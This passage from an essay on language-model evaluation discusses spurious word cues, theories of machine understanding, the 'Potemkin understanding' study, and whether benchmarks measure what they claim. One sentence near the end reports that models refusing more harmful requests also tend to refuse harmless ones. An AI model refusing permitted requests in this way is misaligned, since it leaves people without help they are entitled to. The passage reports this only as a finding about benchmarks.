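| Wording | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "was" with praise ("was great") | 90 | 0 |
| "wasn't" with criticism ("wasn't disappointing") | 10 | 0 |
| "was" with criticism ("was disappointing") | 0 | 60 |
| "wasn't" with praise ("wasn't great") | 0 | 40 |

"Wasn't" occurs in 50 reviews, 40 of them negative, so it predicts the label with 80% accuracy. Praise occurs in 130 reviews, 90 of them positive, so it predicts the label with only 69% accuracy. Neither would predict the label if the two wordings for each label were equally common, but changing "was" to "wasn't" would still reverse the sentiment.

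Eisenstein concludes that neither property distinguishes negation from words like "great", and that researchers need knowledge of the task to decide which cues are a problem. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly separates irrelevant words from words the label depends on, and finds that neither Gardner's rule nor invariance suits the second kind.

The word "not" affects what a sentence means, but its association with a particular label can also be an accident of the dataset. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words go with contradictions in crowdsourced inference data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions. It therefore seems better to ask whether a rule is spurious than whether a word is. "Not" belongs in any test of inference, but the rule that "not" signals contradiction doesn't hold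 outside datasets like SNLI. Researchers can expose such a rule by writing new items for which it gives the wrong answer, like the pair about skateboards that did not tip over.

### What understanding might require

If a model gets such items right as well, whether it understands them depends partly on what one means by understanding.

One view is that behaving as if one understands is enough for understanding. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) holds that a concept has meaning only through its practical consequences, so a system that behaves in every relevant way as if it understood does understand. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) considers an imaginary machine that excels at every possible language benchmark. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that inner workings matter too, since a machine might just look up its answers in an immense table. *Do Zombies Understand?* replies that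 this is less of a worry if the machine must physically exist and meet such a demanding standard, presumably because nobody could build a table that large.

On this view, a bag-of-words model lacks an understanding of implicature because it fails on other tasks, as the one in the IMPPRES paper did even on plain contradictions. By the same standard, even a very high score on a single benchmark is weak evidence of understanding.

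Others want evidence about the mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that research on the inner workings of language models makes it increasingly hard to portray them as mere imitators of linguistic patterns. They propose several tiers of understanding instead of a yes-or-no answer, and note that models differ from people in using many mechanisms side by side. A model could therefore have both a word-cue shortcut and a general method for the same task. A bag-of-words check can't show which of them produced an answer, because it examines the data and not the model.

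A third approach starts from Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how well a system does on a particular occasion. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student may perform badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers readily apply the first half of this distinction to language models but often forget the second. They describe several ways in which a test can hide an ability:

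- The task may demand something extra. Asking a model which of two sentences is better English often gives worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigns to them.
- People may get more help. In one study, people beat models at grammar in deeply nested sentences, but they had received instructions and training. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.
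- The model may have too little computation. One experimental model chose the wrong word for a sentence about jars after a few internal steps and the right one after more.
- Another mechanism may interfere. Small networks trained on arithmetic can learn a general method while memorised answers still lower their test scores.

A model may also fail a test about other people's beliefs because it can't answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it gives to possible answers show that it has the relevant ability (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

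For embeddings, the probe, the pooling and the cosine formula could all hide an ability in this way. But appeals to hidden competence can explain away any failure, so they are convincing only if someone names the obstacle, removes it and sees the score rise, as Lampinen did. Hidden competence may also be of little use in practice, because a company that buys an embedding for its classifier gets only the vector and can't use information that the network left out of it.

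Millière and Rathkopf also criticise the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it doesn't do a task the way people do. A network that uses its own general method for addition can add, unlike one that has only memorised a table of sums. The test is whether the method works on new cases. The rule for "some" and "not" fails this test because it doesn't work outside the templates, not because people don't use it.

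In 2022, Samuel Bowman warned fellow researchers against underclaiming. He argued that, in reaction to hype, they had described the limits of language technology in misleading ways, for example by citing old models' failures as if they applied to the best current ones. He thought this damaged researchers' credibility and left people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary among people, so performing worse than people doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

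In the pilot study, embeddings lost to word counts in 31 of 364 comparisons. Many of these losses were tiny, and the models were from 2024 or earlier. The study could easily be misused to claim that embeddings lose to word counts in general.

### Potemkin understanding

A high score might not show understanding even on a test with no word cues. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions can expose it. Models may misunderstand in ways that those questions don't detect.

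They formalise this by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a minimal set of texts S such that, for any interpretation a person could have:

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets the keystone right therefore understands the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets the keystone right but its f differs from f* elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, fake settlements built to impress visitors. The bag of tokens on Task 10 is an extreme case of the same problem, since no person would think entailment means that a text contains both "some" and "not".

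The main experiment used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. Mancoridis and colleagues then tested whether the models could apply the concepts they had defined correctly. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

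The potemkin rate is the share of these applications that a model got wrong. For classification, where guessing is right half the time, the researchers doubled the share so that guessing gives a rate of 1.

| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme? | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generation | Construct a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
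| Editing | Complete a partly hidden haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

A second test measured whether models were consistent. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, and later judged whether its own text was an example. About 11% of these judgements, on average, contradicted how the text had been written. Doubled as before, this gives an average incoherence score of 0.22, with a range from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

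In a third test, models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly, then answered the new questions and graded their own answers. The potemkin rate was 0.62, which corresponds to a wrong grade about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because it doesn't count mistakes that a model accepts as correct. But calculation slips and ambiguous questions can also raise the rate, so not every disagreement shows that a model misunderstood the concept.

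The study's most serious gap is that it has no human baseline. Its argument requires that people who can define a concept can also apply it, but the study supports this only with examples of mistakes that people supposedly wouldn't make. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to use them. This seems right, and it means that a definition alone isn't a keystone for people either. The post still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, on the grounds that people would probably make fewer mistakes.

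The post also claims that the researchers inflated their numbers by doubling them, and it halves all three rates to correct for this. But the paper doubled only the classification rate, so halving the other two is a mistake. Models got 40% of the generation and editing tasks wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues tried to address weak keystones by also requiring several correct classifications. This only modestly raised the share of concepts that models "understood". But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right. Even a system with 95% accuracy would get all ten right only about 60% of the time, if its errors were independent.

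Some newer evidence suggests that models and people make more similar mistakes than the argument assumes. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in a problem about everyday causes and effects led people and language models to similar errors. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and prompt format, gemma-4-12b matched individual participants as closely as the human benchmark did. These problems are quite different from defining a haiku or finding a dominant strategy, so the result doesn't refute the potemkin study, but it does show that researchers have to measure how people fail before calling a model's failures inhuman.

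### How often benchmarks justify their claims

Developers could settle some of these questions when they build a benchmark by stating what it should measure and testing whether it does. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often developers do this, drawing on 29 expert reviewers to assess 445 articles that presented language model benchmarks at six leading conferences.

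| What the article did | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with similar ones | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) are of contested concepts, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the articles have a widely agreed definition. The 53.4% is also generous, because using real-world tasks could count as evidence of validity even if nobody had checked whether they could be solved with word counts. The percentages are approximate because the reviewers had to use judgement. On the 46 articles that two people reviewed, their agreement averaged κ = 0.52.

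Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately for skills that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure, such as following a strict answer format. They also want developers who reuse a dataset to report its known limitations, such as the regularities in Task 10's source.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of benchmarks by running 53 models on 56 of them and comparing the rankings. Two benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks for different abilities do.

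Capability benchmarks often failed the second condition. For example, model rankings agreed about as well between a reasoning test and a knowledge test as between two tests of the same kind. Safety benchmarks often ranked models differently even when they had the same stated purpose. In a regression on scoring format and concept, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (0.275 against 0.138).

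BBQ, a popular test for social bias, has an item that says Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

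A high correlation between two tests doesn't prove that they measure the same thing. Children's height correlates with their vocabulary because both increase with age, and larger or newer models may likewise improve at reasoning and knowledge together. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of this general improvement. Their method worked well where models that do better on one concept tend to do worse on the other. For example, models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and the benchmarks for these two behaviors clearly measured different things.

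The same comparison is possible with the pilot study's published scores. Tasks 1 and 10 both belong to PUB's implicature group, but their rankings of the fourteen models have a Spearman correlation of only 0.60. Task 1's ranking correlates more strongly, at 0.83, with the models' average over all seven datasets. If both tasks measured a distinct ability to understand implicature, one would expect Task 1's ranking to correlate more strongly with Task 10's than with the average. But with only fourteen models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.60 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so the result justifies examining the two tasks more closely but doesn't prove that they measure different things.
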